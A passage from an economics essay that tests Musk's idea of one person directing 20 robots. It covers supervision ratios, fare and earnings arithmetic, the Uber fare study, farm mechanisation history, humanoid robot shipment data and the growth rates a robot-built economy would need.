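
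Laws can also limit how many robots one person directs. Human Progress noted that China long required about one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, and has since loosened the rule. Under such a rule, a driver with 20 cars would need six colleagues on duty, no matter how well the cars drove themselves.

### Why a company can run more robots per person

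Waymo's agents form a pool, so any free agent can help a car that needs it. Aircraft researchers call this "m:N" operation, where *m* remote pilots together manage *N* aircraft. Saephan and Sadler (2025) study it for NASA in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*.

Pooling operators keeps more robots working. Suppose five contractors each run 20 of the robots in the earlier example. Working separately, they keep about 84 of the 100 robots going. If they share all 100 and help whichever has waited longest, the same queueing model gives 91, and the average wait falls from 83 seconds to 30. This assumes that any of the five can take over any robot's problem as quickly as the person who set the job, which may be unrealistic in building work. Pooling therefore favors a fleet with a control room, whereas Musk describes one person leasing 20 robots alone.

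### Delivery, warehouses and homes

In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams said that using delivery drones at scale makes business sense, but that one person will have to be responsible for many of them. As in the swarm trials, delivery drones mostly do the same thing as one another.

Warehouse robots have to handle objects, which is closer to housework. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) describes robots that push objects in cluttered scenes while a person occasionally guides them. One operator guided four robots at once through 20 scenes. With five minutes allowed per attempt, this took at most 25 minutes of the operator's time instead of 100. The operator was therefore up to four times as productive, although planning took slightly longer and the robots succeeded slightly less often. The experiment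 is seven years old and tested no more than four robots, so it doesn't show how many of today's robots one person could direct.

Home robots are further behind. While a 1X employee guides NEO through an unfamiliar chore, that person can direct only that one robot.

Over a longer period, the number of robots one person can direct depends on the share of the robots' work that needs a person's guidance. If each robot works four hours a day and needs 30 minutes of guidance, one person can direct eight robots at most. To direct 20, the person could spend no more than 12 minutes a day on each. A robot that folds familiar laundry by itself might already stay within this limit on an ordinary day, but guiding it through cleaning an oven for the first time might use up the guidance time it had saved over a month.

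People supervise current personal robots during familiar chores and teleoperate them for the rest. Owners cannot yet delegate every household goal to them. The remote operators work for the manufacturer, so the owner does not end up directing a team of robots.

### Directing AI agents

The same calculation applies to people who run several AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer. An agent can write code for an hour without attention, but if checking the code takes half an hour, one person can keep only three agents busy. People spend more time checking agents' work than rescuing agents that have stopped.

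*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models firms in which junior workers pass hard problems to experts. AI makes errors that look correct, and only someone who knows the subject can catch them. As AI improves, the number of junior workers per expert first falls and later rises. In the version where AI takes over routine tasks, firms at first need fewer juniors but almost as many experts to solve what the juniors cannot. Later, better-trained juniors pass fewer problems to experts, so each expert can oversee more juniors.

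*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows that AI can lead to fewer layers of management, with more subordinates under each manager, if removing a layer does not raise costs. Both papers are theoretical, and neither includes a count of how many agents a person can run. But Xu and colleagues' result is a useful warning for the early years of home robots too, when a contractor may spend more time inspecting her robots' work than she once spent inspecting her employees'.

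### Whether the robots would still need a director

If each robot needs 30 seconds of attention a day, directing 20 of them takes ten minutes. The director could take on more than 600 others and still be busy for less than 70 percent of an eight-hour day, but her customers could also direct robots themselves. A homeowner who can get a clean kitchen by asking her own robot has no reason to hire somebody to ask for her.

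Olsen and Goodrich call robots that act with no human involvement an "ultimately marginal goal", because people want machines that do what people want. Somebody will always have to say what that is, and in a house it is the person who lives there. Olsen and Goodrich also accept that when the software can solve the whole problem, "the human is not required at all."

Some work would remain for a person other than the customer, who might be needed to inspect wiring, deal with a flood or accept legal responsibility for the result. That person could accept responsibility without watching 20 robots, and an insurer or the manufacturer could accept it instead. A hotel or a building site would still need someone to decide which jobs come first, until software does that too.

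The number of directors an economy needs also depends on how long robots work before needing help and how long the help takes. If 100 million robots work day and night and each needs 30 seconds of help every ten minutes, directing them would employ about 30 million people who work 40-hour weeks and are busy no more than 70 percent of the time. That is about three robots per employee, because the robots work 168 hours a week. If each robot needs that help only once a day, the number falls to about 200,000 people. Directing robots could therefore employ a large share of the workforce only while robots still need help often.

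That makes Musk's contractor a narrow case. Her robots must be reliable enough for one person to run 20 of them, but still need enough skilled attention that customers cannot lease them and do without her. Musk was describing the end of the period in which both conditions hold when he told Patel that companies with people in the loop would lose to those without. In the queueing example, three of the 20 robots are idle at any moment only because they depend on a person, and a competitor whose robots need nobody would have all 20 working.

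## What a person who directs twenty robots would earn

If cars and robots became reliable enough for one person to run 20 of them, Musk's driver and his contractor would each produce about 20 times as much as before. They would earn 20 times as much only if customers kept paying the old price and the makers of the machines kept their prices low.

### The first driver and the drivers who follow her

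The numbers in this example are invented. A taxi takes $35 an hour in fares and costs $10 an hour to lease and run, so a driver with one car earns $25 an hour. The first driver to lease 20 self-driving cars on the same terms earns 20 × ($35 − $10) = $500 an hour. Musk's arithmetic holds for her because 20 extra cars in a large city are too few to lower fares.

Other drivers will want $500 an hour too. If anyone can lease cars, they will keep adding them, and fares will fall until a person with 20 cars earns no more than the $25 she could get elsewhere. Each car then has to bring in only $1.25 an hour above its cost:

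fares per car per hour = 10 + 25/20 = $11.25

Fares have fallen by about 68 percent. The person directing 20 cars earns $25 an hour again, and riders have received the whole gain.

How many drivers keep their work depends on how much ridership grows when the fare falls, which the price elasticity of demand measures. If this elasticity is one, people spend the same total on rides whatever the fare, so the lower fare leads to about 3.1 times as many rides. Since each director supplies 20 times as many rides as before, the city needs about 16 percent of its drivers. Keeping all of them would take 20 times as many rides, which requires an elasticity of about 2.6.

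| Cars per person | Fares per car per hour after entry | Drivers still needed if elasticity is 1 | Elasticity at which all drivers keep their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35.00 | 100% | – |
| 2 | $22.50 | 78% | 1.6 |
| 5 | $15.00 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 20 | $11.25 | 16% | 2.6 |
| 100 | $10.25 | 3% | 3.7 |

Going from 20 cars per person to 100 saves riders only another dollar, because fares cannot stay below the $10 that a car costs, but it removes four fifths of the remaining jobs. An elasticity of 2.6 is possible if cheap taxis persuade many households to give up their own cars, but it would be risky to rely on that.

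Musk's cars also run day and night. At $500 an hour for all 168 hours of the week, the first director would collect $84,000, which is 84 times what a driver makes in 40 hours. But her competitors' cars could also run while nobody directs them, and competition could push her margin down. She would need only 30 cents per car per hour to make $1,000 a week, and about 4 percent of the drivers would be enough. This assumes that riders want as many cars at four in the morning as at six in the evening. They don't, so the true figure would be higher.

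The example also assumes that drivers can still earn $25 an hour in some other job. If many displaced drivers looked for work at once and pay elsewhere fell, those who still directed cars would earn less too.

### What happened when Uber changed its fares

Entry of this kind has happened among Uber drivers. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, studied Uber's basic service in 36 American cities from June 2014 to January 2017. When Uber raised fares, drivers' hourly earnings rose at first. Drivers then worked more hours while passengers took fewer trips, so the cars spent more time empty. After about eight weeks, hourly earnings before car expenses had returned to roughly their earlier level. A 10 percent fare increase reduced the share of time drivers spent carrying passengers by about 7 percent and raised their hourly earnings by 0.7 percent, which is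 statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The process also worked in reverse when Uber cut fares sharply in many cities in January 2015 and January 2016. Drivers' hourly earnings hardly changed in the long run. Hall and Knoepfle were employees and shareholders of Uber, and the company had an interest in showing that fare cuts did not hurt drivers. But the mechanism is not unique to Uber. Hall and colleagues compare their result to an older study, which found that American estate agents, who earn a fixed percentage of each sale, do not earn more where houses cost more, because high commissions attract more agents.

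So a company could not protect Musk's driver by refusing to lower fares. If Tesla kept them at $35, people would keep adding cars until each one carried passengers about a third as often and took in $11.25 an hour on average. Riders would get shorter waits instead of cheaper trips, and the director of 20 cars would still earn $25.

Eight weeks was long enough for Uber drivers because most of them already had cars. Factories would have to build each fleet of 20 robots, so the first directors might enjoy high margins for longer. Many people want to try. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleets are the new crypto treasury for zombie companies* that KIDZ AI, a children's coding school turned cryptocurrency holding company worth $2.4 million, wanted 500 Tesla robotaxis. Buying 500 of Tesla's two-seat Cybercabs would cost $15 million at the November price.

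### Why a maker would lease out a car for less than it earns

As with the cleaner's robot, a company that makes the only suitable car can take the gain by charging more for the lease. It can raise the cost of a car from $10 an hour to $33.75, and with fares at $35 an hour the driver still earns $25 an hour from 20 cars. The maker collects an extra $475 an hour from her fleet, and riders gain nothing.

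The maker would lower fares if that brought in enough extra riders. With an elasticity of 2.6, it would make the most money at a fare of about $18. Riders would save almost half, and the city would need a little over a quarter of its drivers, who would still earn $25.

Musk has been making this offer since 2019, when he told Tesla owners they could add their cars to a taxi network and make as much as $30,000 a year in gross profit per car. Lambert (2026), in *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one*, says no owner can yet run a car as a robotaxi, although some paid up to $15,000 for the software. He argues that Tesla would keep the cars if they made money. MisterGreen, a Dutch leasing company, bought more than 4,000 Teslas, expecting them to hold their value and eventually earn taxi income. Tesla then cut new car prices for two years, used Teslas lost value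 about three times as fast as other used cars, and MisterGreen went bankrupt.

Manufacturers routinely sell profitable machines. A sale brings in cash at once and passes the risk to the buyer, who may be better than the maker at cleaning, parking and repairing cars in her own town. Lambert's argument therefore goes too far, but it does show that a maker has no reason to set a price that leaves most of the profit with the buyer.

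In September 2026 Tesla began circulating a form for businesses interested in buying fleets of Cybercabs. Buyers would split the revenue with Tesla. Dow (2026), in *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales*, calls the form the first step towards letting outsiders make money from Tesla's self-driving software. In November Tesla let a limited group of customers order a Cybercab for personal use, at $29,990 plus $299 a month. Musk said the monthly fee was too high and suggested about $115. According to EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026), the car runs only in areas that Tesla enables and can later change. Owners need Tesla's permission to carry passengers for money, even on another company's platform, and they pay for insurance, parking, charging and cleaning.

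Musk also said that Tesla would keep the "vast majority" of Cybercabs, so by his account few drivers will have a fleet.

Musk told Pool that drivers could rent the machines, but the November offer is to sell them, and 20 cars would cost about $600,000. Spread over five years, the purchase price and the subscription come to roughly $9,600 a year for each car, or $3.20 an hour if a car works 3,000 hours a year. The invented figure of $10 leaves $6.80 for insurance, electricity, cleaning, repairs and interest, so the example is not biased against Musk.

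Leasing for a fixed fee would also make the driver's income much riskier. As *Uber vs. Taxi* (Angrist, Caldwell and Hall, 2017) describes, taxi drivers in most American cities traditionally paid a fixed daily or weekly amount to lease a medallion, a permit to operate a taxi, and kept every fare. Uber drivers instead give the company a share of each fare, so the company also earns less on a bad day.

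With one car and fares of $35, a 10 percent fall in fares cuts the driver's hourly income from $25 to $21.50. With 20 cars on a fixed lease and fares of $11.25, the same fall cuts her hourly income from $25 to $2.50, and with a slightly larger fall she would lose money.

### What the contractor could keep

The contractor has better prospects than the driver, because part of her work is hard to replace. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a renovation takes 100 hours of work and the contractor charges $60 an hour, or $6,000. Robots that cost $6 an hour can now do 95 hours of that work as fast as she did. She spends the other five visiting the site, agreeing on a price, checking the wiring and taking responsibility for anything that goes wrong.

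If she still charged $6,000, she would pay $570 for the robots and earn $1,086 an hour, about 18 times as much as before. If other contractors can do the same, the price falls to about $870, of which $570 pays for the robots and $300 for her five hours, and she earns $60 an hour again. An elasticity of demand of about 1.6 would then keep every contractor busy. The drivers needed a higher elasticity because their price fell less.

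If the elasticity of demand is two, customers would want almost 48 times as many renovations at $870, but the existing contractors can manage only 20 times as many. The price settles at about $1,340, and the contractor earns about $154 an hour, or 2.6 times her old pay, until more people qualify. So directing robots can raise pay a good deal when qualified people are scarce and customers want much more of the work, though customers still receive most of the gain.

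Licences limit entry by law, but the gain goes to whoever holds them. If a city issued so few robotaxi permits that fares stayed at $35, someone who already held 20 could earn $500 an hour. Someone who had to lease them would pay up to $23.75 an hour for each and could be left with $25 an hour in total, like a taxi driver who leases a medallion. An electrician's licence is better for the worker because its holder has to do the work herself and cannot lease it out.

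Local knowledge might protect her earnings for a while. A contractor who knows which houses in town have bad foundations will quote more accurately than a stranger, and customers will pay something for her track record. But the robots working in those houses also gather this knowledge, and their maker may be able to keep it.

Liability gives customers a reason to hire a person even when the robots could work alone, but they will pay less for that protection as the robots make fewer mistakes. Banerjee and colleagues compare people and AI on cost after counting the risk of errors, legal breaches and damage to reputation. If a homeowner hiring the robots directly can expect $400 worth of damage per renovation, and a contractor would prevent it, she is worth her $300. If better robots reduce the expected damage to $200, the homeowner will pay her no more than $40 an hour for the same five hours.

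### How pay depends on the number of workers a person directs

People already direct 20 workers without earning 20 workers' pay, because the workers have to be paid and other people could do the directing. Two classic economic theories explain who directs and how much they earn.

In *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (Lucas, 1978), differences in managerial talent determine who becomes a manager, who becomes an employee and how large each firm is. The economist Luis Garicano calls the theory's main result the "scale of operations effect". A more talented manager can run a larger firm well, so earnings rise more than in proportion to talent.

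In a simple version, the employees are robots. A director with talent z and n robots produces z × n^g, where g is less than one because she has less attention for each robot as she adds more. She keeps adding them until the next one would produce only enough to cover its lease. Her number of robots and her income are then both proportional to z^(1/(1−g)). If g is 0.8, someone who is 10 percent better runs 61 percent more robots and earns 61 percent more. The least talented person who chooses to direct robots earns what she could get as an employee, just as the taxi director ends up at $25.

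Rosen (1982), in *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings*, adds that talent at the top of a firm improves the work of everybody below, and that this effect multiplies down the chain of command. Very able people therefore control disproportionately large firms and can receive enormous rewards. The thin margins in the taxi example have a similar effect. If one director keeps her cars 5 percent busier than other directors do, she takes an extra 56 cents per car, and her income rises by about 45 percent, from $25 to about $36.

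*Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs* (Hubbard and Garicano, 2016) tests for this mechanism in census data on American law offices. Lawyers' earnings became much more unequal between 1977 and 1992, and the number of associates per partner changed in ways that fit the theory. Lawyers are a useful comparison because partners apply their judgement through their associates' work, but associates need far more supervision than the robots Musk has in mind.

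*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), by Alex Farach of Microsoft, applies these ideas to AI. Farach assumes that each worker takes up a certain fraction of a manager's time. AI reduces the routine part of that fraction, but a person still has to make some decisions, such as whether to cut through a wall, because they have serious consequences and nobody can easily try out the alternatives first. If those decisions take a fraction f of the manager's time per worker, she can never direct more than 1/f workers, however good the AI becomes. With f at 5 percent, the limit is 20. In one of Farach's illustrations, f is 6 percent, and a manager who starts with about three workers approaches a limit of almost 17.

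Pay in this model rises more slowly than the number of workers directed. With the labour share Farach uses in his illustrations, a manager who directs 20 times as many workers as another earns about seven times as much. Even that assumes no one new can become a manager, whereas in the taxi example newcomers bring the director's income back down.

In the model, if all managers face the same limit, more able ones reach it sooner, so pay inequality among them rises and later disappears. If some managers need less time per worker for the difficult decisions, and AI also helps them faster, inequality rises above its final level and then falls back to it. In one illustration, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to about 0.28 and eventually settles at 0.23. In another, where AI helps managers more evenly, it rises to 0.23 without going higher first.

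Farach assumed, rather than measured, how long difficult decisions take, and he warns that the numbers are not evidence about firms. They do suggest that the high pay of the first people to direct many robots could be temporary, though it might last a long time. In one run, the slowest manager came close to her limit only when the firm had over 300,000 times as much AI as at the point where the overshooting example reached 0.28.

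### What tractors did for farmers

Machines have already greatly increased what one person can do on an American farm. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) reports that farms had 21.6 million work animals in 1900. By 1960 they had 3 million horses and mules and 4.7 million tractors. The number of farms fell from 5.7 million in 1900 to 2.1 million a century later, while the average farm grew from 146 acres to 441, according to *Milestones in U.S. Farming and Farm Policy*.

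The share of Americans living on farms fell from 39 percent to about 1 percent while the country grew from 76 million people to 281 million. The number of people on farms therefore fell from about 30 million to about 3 million, and those 3 million worked almost the same amount of land. Yields also rose, so output per person on a farm increased more than tenfold.

Most of the gain from tractors went to people who buy food. White explains in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that horses and mules ate more than a fifth of the food they helped to grow. Tractors ran on cheaper fuel, and farmers passed the savings on. Consumers spent a shrinking share of their income on food. White estimates that without the tractor, the United States would have been almost 10 percent poorer in 1955, mainly because millions of people would have stayed on farms instead of working elsewhere.

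Farmers' incomes did not rise anywhere near tenfold relative to other people's. One way to check is to divide farming's share of GDP by its share of workers, which gives the average value a farm worker produced relative to the national average.

| Year | Share of workers in farming | Farming's share of GDP | Value produced per farm worker, compared with the national average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 21.5% | 7.7% | 36% |
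| 1945 | 16% | 6.8% | 43% |
| 1970 | 4% | 2.3% | 58% |
| 2000–02 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 37% |

The calculation is rough, because many farmers also had other jobs and crop prices vary from year to year. But after 70 years of mechanisation, a farm worker produced about as much value relative to everyone else as in 1930, and farmers had become richer because the whole country had.

Farm households eventually caught up. Living History Farm's *Making Money* says they earned about 70 percent as much as urban households in the 1930s, and quotes the economist Bruce Gardner's finding that they matched or exceeded other households in the 1990s. By 2002 their average income was nearly $8,000 above the national average. Dimitri and colleagues attribute much of the gain to off-farm work. The share of farms with income from such work rose from just over half in 1970 to 93 percent by 2002.

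Federal support also kept farm incomes higher than the market would have. The government began supporting crop prices in 1933, when farmers were poor even by Depression standards. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, farmers could hand over crops instead of repaying government loans whenever prices fell, and the surplus piled up in public warehouses as productivity rose after the war. Without this support, food would probably have been cheaper and more people would have left farming sooner.

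Tractor makers sold their machines instead of farming the land themselves, which is further evidence against Lambert's argument. They also competed hard. In 1922 Ford cut the price of its tractor from $625 to $395 and International Harvester matched it. By the early 1930s seven companies dominated the industry, but a farmer could still choose between them and decide for herself which fields to plough.

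A farmer also supplied skill, and often land, that the manufacturer lacked. Farmers were in a harder position than taxi drivers in one respect, because people can only eat so much and demand for food could not grow enough to keep most farmers in work. But the tractor took decades to spread, and half of all farms survived from 1945 to 1970, while farmers' children found jobs in factories and offices. Taxi drivers might have to find other work in the time it takes to build the self-driving cars.

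## How fast the number of robots and total output could grow

American farmers took decades to replace their horses with tractors. Musk expects robots to transform the whole economy in about ten years, starting from very few humanoids. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted a little over 22,000 humanoid shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. By comparison, factories already have 5 million ordinary industrial robots.

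### Where humanoid robots stand at the end of 2026

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots exist, and estimates of how many were shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese companies alone had shipped more than 30,000, as ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reported. The head of another Chinese industry body put the figure above 40,000, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. Both the lowest and highest counts give Chinese companies about 97 percent of the total.

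Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) gives Counterpoint's market shares for the third quarter of 2026, when makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids.

| Maker (all Chinese) | Share of shipments | Main uses | What the robots cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 28.8% | Guiding visitors, theme parks, factory trials | No public price |
| Unitree | 26.1% | Research, education, entertainment | $4,900 to $29,900, depending on the model |
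| UBTech | 19.8% | Car and electronics factories | About $95,000 in revenue per robot, including services |
| Booster Robotics | 5.3% | Software developers, education, robot competitions | Not known |
| Galbot | 5.0% | Shops and pharmacies | No public price |

Prices this low suggest that a humanoid body need not be expensive. But the cheapest models are small machines for laboratories and shows, and UBTech earns several times as much from each of its factory robots.

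American companies are far behind. Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred humanoids at most in 2025, out of a total of about 13,000, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that Fortune (2026) reported. Counterpoint put the total at 16,000 and Tesla's share at nearly 5 percent, or just under 800 robots.

Most of these robots don't do ordinary work. Counterpoint found that more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. In factories, humanoids mostly carry, sort and inspect things. AgiBot says more than 1,000 of its robots work in Chinese factories, and Galbot says it has robots in about 200 shops. Neither figure measures how much work the robots do or how often people have to help them. In homes, a NEO still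 needs a remote operator for unfamiliar chores.

Forecasters expect rapid growth anyway. IDC (2026), another research firm, forecasts that makers will ship more than 510,000 humanoids worldwide in 2030. The bank Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 in China alone, not counting prototypes and robots that makers use themselves, according to an article published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Omdia thinks annual shipments could pass a million in the early 2030s. RBC Capital Markets, also a bank, projects a market of $9 trillion by 2050, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026).

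Morgan Stanley has raised its forecasts repeatedly, so these numbers may turn out too low. Even so, they imply a much slower start than Musk expects. If shipments grow by the same percentage each year, from 50,000 in 2026 to IDC's 510,000 in 2030, makers will have shipped about 1.1 million robots by the end of 2030.

### What Tesla promised and what it delivered

Tesla alone wants to reach that number sooner. On an October 2026 earnings call, Musk said the company had installed the "vast majority" of a production line in Fremont, California, that can make a million Optimus robots a year. He thought reaching that rate would take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). That is less definite than the end-of-2027 aim Gioino reported. In December, Musk put large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla’s Optimus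 Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*).

Tesla delivered about 37,000 cars a week in the third quarter of 2026. It would have to make more than half as many robots as cars within about a year of starting production. Outsiders can't tell how much progress it has made, because its quarterly report left the Optimus production figure blank.

Tesla has set ambitious dates before.

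| Target | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017 | Tesla reached that rate in the summer of 2018 |
| 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, or roughly 10,000 by another of Musk's forecasts | Outside estimates range from a few hundred to about 800 |
| Optimus robots for Tesla's own factories in 2025 | In January 2026 Musk admitted that none was doing useful work |
| "High production" and robots for other companies in 2026 | Early production began in October 2026, and Musk expects the first outside deliveries around the end of 2027 |

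The two production forecasts for 2025 come from The Verge's *Tesla says production-ready Optimus robot is coming soon* and from Electrek, which also reported Musk's admission. The other targets come from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*. The Model 3 is the best argument for taking Tesla's targets seriously, because the company reached its target production rate about half a year late. But a car maker can buy windshields and wheels from existing suppliers. According to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest one limits how fast the robot can be built.

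The design isn't finished either. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reported that Tesla is still changing the hand and doubts the reliability of its custom gears. Fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate things and tough enough for constant use, and they can't heal as skin does. Musk said Tesla has to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month. The company plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks and collect data, which is up to a week's output at the rate it hopes to reach.

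A more modest target is probably a better guide to the next few months. Schurman (2026), in *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up*, reported that Tesla plans to build 1,000 Optimus robots a week, or about 50,000 a year. That would roughly match Counterpoint's projection for all makers worldwide in 2026.

### The arithmetic of doubling

If Tesla reaches 20,000 robots a week, it will make about a million a year. At that rate, making one for each of the world's 8.2 billion people would take 8,200 years, even if none wore out. If each robot lasts five years, Tesla could keep only 5 million in use, or one for every 1,640 people. Tesla also hopes eventually to make 10 million a year in Texas, which would keep 50 million in use.

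How fast the number of robots grows therefore depends on how fast the number of factories grows. Going from a million robots to one per person is roughly an 8,000-fold increase, or about 13 doublings. Giving everyone 20 robots, like Musk's contractor, takes a little over 17.

| Time the number of robots takes to double | From 1 million to one robot per person | From 1 million to 20 per person |
|---|---|---|
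| 6 months | 6.5 years | 9 years |
| 1 year | 13 years | 17 years |
| 2 years | 26 years | 35 years |
| 3 years | 39 years | 52 years |

Musk's latest date for a "universal epic income" is the end of 2036. If the world has a million humanoids at the end of 2028, the number would have to double about every seven months to reach one per person by then. IDC forecasts a million around 2030, which would require even faster doubling.

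Later doublings also require making many more robots than early ones. If the number doubles every year, factories have to make more than 4 billion robots in the last year, plus replacements for worn-out ones. The world now makes roughly 90 million cars and 1.2 billion smartphones a year.

### How fast the economy would have to grow

A tenfold increase in the economy in ten years, as in Musk's scenario, would require growth of about 26 percent a year, compounded. World output has grown by 6 or 7 percent in its best years since 1950. China grew by about 10 percent a year for three decades after 1980, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes 24 years. The American economy grew by 17 to 19 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, but it was putting unemployed people and idle factories to work on war orders, and the growth soon ended. Small countries have sometimes grown faster after finding oil, as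 Guyana did in 2022, when its output rose by more than 60 percent.

So no large economy has come close to what Musk expects for a whole decade. That doesn't rule it out, because all these economies needed people to run the new machines. China, for example, could move farmers into factories only until it began to run out of farmers.

A robot that does as much in an hour as an average worker and runs all 168 hours of the week would replace about four full-time workers. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, and an economy ten times as large would need extra work equal to nine times what they do now. That would take about 7.7 billion robots, or nearly one per person. The United States, with about 170 million workers, would need about 360 million. Growing from one million American robots at the end of 2028 to 360 million at the end of 2036 would take eight and a half doublings, or one about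 every 11 months.

This estimate leaves out the time robots spend charging and under repair, and assumes that buildings, vehicles and power stations multiply as well. But AI software could do much of the extra office work without any robots.

### Machines that make machines

Whether an economy could double every year depends on how long its machines take to produce their own value. A simple formula gives the growth rate:

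g = s/T − d

T is the number of years that machines and buildings take to produce output equal to their own value. s is the share of output that people reinvest, and d is the share of machines and buildings that wears out each year.

In a rich country today, T is about three years, people reinvest about a fifth of output, and about 5 percent of capital wears out every year. This gives growth of 0.2/3 − 0.05, or a bit under 2 percent a year. Reinvesting more would raise growth for a while, but the extra machines would soon stand idle for lack of workers. If robots could do all the work, that limit would disappear, and reinvesting four fifths of output would give growth of about 22 percent a year.

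The formula also shows that fast growth can conflict with a high income. If machines take three years to reproduce their own value (T = 3), growth of 26 percent a year requires reinvesting 93 percent of output, which leaves people 7 percent to live on instead of 80. After ten years, total output would be ten times as large, but people would be consuming a little less than they do now. They could then invest much less and live very well, but they would have to agree to wait until then. The economy can grow this quickly and pay people well at the same time only if machines reproduce their own value in much less than three years.

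In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that output could double about once a year if robots did the work. He used American government tables from 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. He then applied a method of the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all these industries could expand together. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, because they would be a small part of total output.

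Binder's answer may be higher than the simple formula's partly because much of today's capital consists of houses, shops and offices, which machines don't need. His machine economy makes mostly machinery, materials and energy. If it reinvested only half its output, it would still double every 20 months, and so would the goods it delivered to people.

Construction time slows this down. Suppose a factory produces its own value in one year and its owners reinvest everything. If new factories started work at once, capacity would double in about eight months, because the first new machines would help to make later ones. If each new factory takes L years to build, the growth rate becomes the solution of

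g = e^(−gL)/T

If new capacity takes two years to build, total capacity doubles in about 20 months instead of eight. Binder includes such delays and still finds a doubling time of well under two years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead compares a robot's price with what it could earn. It puts the price of the best humanoids at about $100,000 and estimates that a capable one would earn twice its cost in a year. The robot would pay for itself within six months, so the number of robots could double in months even without outside investors. Binder's example has an even shorter payback time. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of one worker who costs $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

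These payback times show why investors would rush in, but they are a poor guide to how long the growth would last. They are based on what a person charges for the same work, and that price will fall once robots are plentiful. After that, growth depends on how much robot time, metal and electricity it takes to build another robot and its share of the factory.

The same paper raises the possibility of robots that copy themselves as fast as fruit flies do, in which case all of industry might double that fast. But robots need refined metals, chips and gears to copy themselves, while fruit flies need only rotting fruit.

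Binder's estimates also start later than Musk's, at the point when AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. In August 2026 he thought current systems were not close to that. If such AI arrived tomorrow, he expects that total production would take several years to double, because the country would first have to build the robots and automated factories. Robot output would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Binder estimates that everyone on Earth could live like a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation. That standard of living would require more than ten times today's physical output. On his account, Musk's date of 2036 would be possible only if full automation were about to happen.

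### Parts, power and permission

Binder thinks hardware will not be the obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than people for half a century, and simple grippers can do a lot if a clever AI controls them. But Tesla's engineers regard the hand as one of the hardest parts of their robot. Both could be right, because arms and grippers might be enough to run a factory designed for machines, while a personal robot has to work in rooms full of things made for human hands. Machines could therefore multiply well before any robot can clean a bathroom properly.

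A humanoid needs dozens of actuators, the combinations of motor and gears that move its joints. Musk told investors in the summer of 2026 that Tesla has had to develop new suppliers for Optimus or make the parts itself, according to a transcript from AllMind. Chinese humanoid makers get more than 90 percent of their key parts from Chinese suppliers, according to China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026). From 29 December 2026, Chinese companies will need export licences to sell robot joints, robot software and large legged robots abroad. Waiting for these licences could delay American makers that rely on Chinese joints, even if the parts are plentiful.

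Materials would matter more once robot production is very large than in the early years. Most actuators use strong magnets made from rare earths. If we assume a robot needs two kilograms of them, a million robots a year would use 2,000 tonnes, a tiny part of the few hundred thousand tonnes the world produces. Four billion robots a year would use 8 million tonnes. Batteries follow a similar pattern. Tesla told investors in mid-2026 that its battery pack capacity was the main limit on producing more cars, but a humanoid's battery holds perhaps a thirtieth as much energy as a car's, so a million robots would need about as many cells as 33,000 cars.

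Electricity could be the tightest limit on growth. If a working robot draws 500 watts, a million robots running day and night use about 4 terawatt-hours a year, which is little for a national grid. One robot for every person would use about 36,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than the roughly 31,000 the world generates now. Twenty per person would need about 23 times the world's present supply, not counting the electricity used by the mines and factories needed to make the robots.

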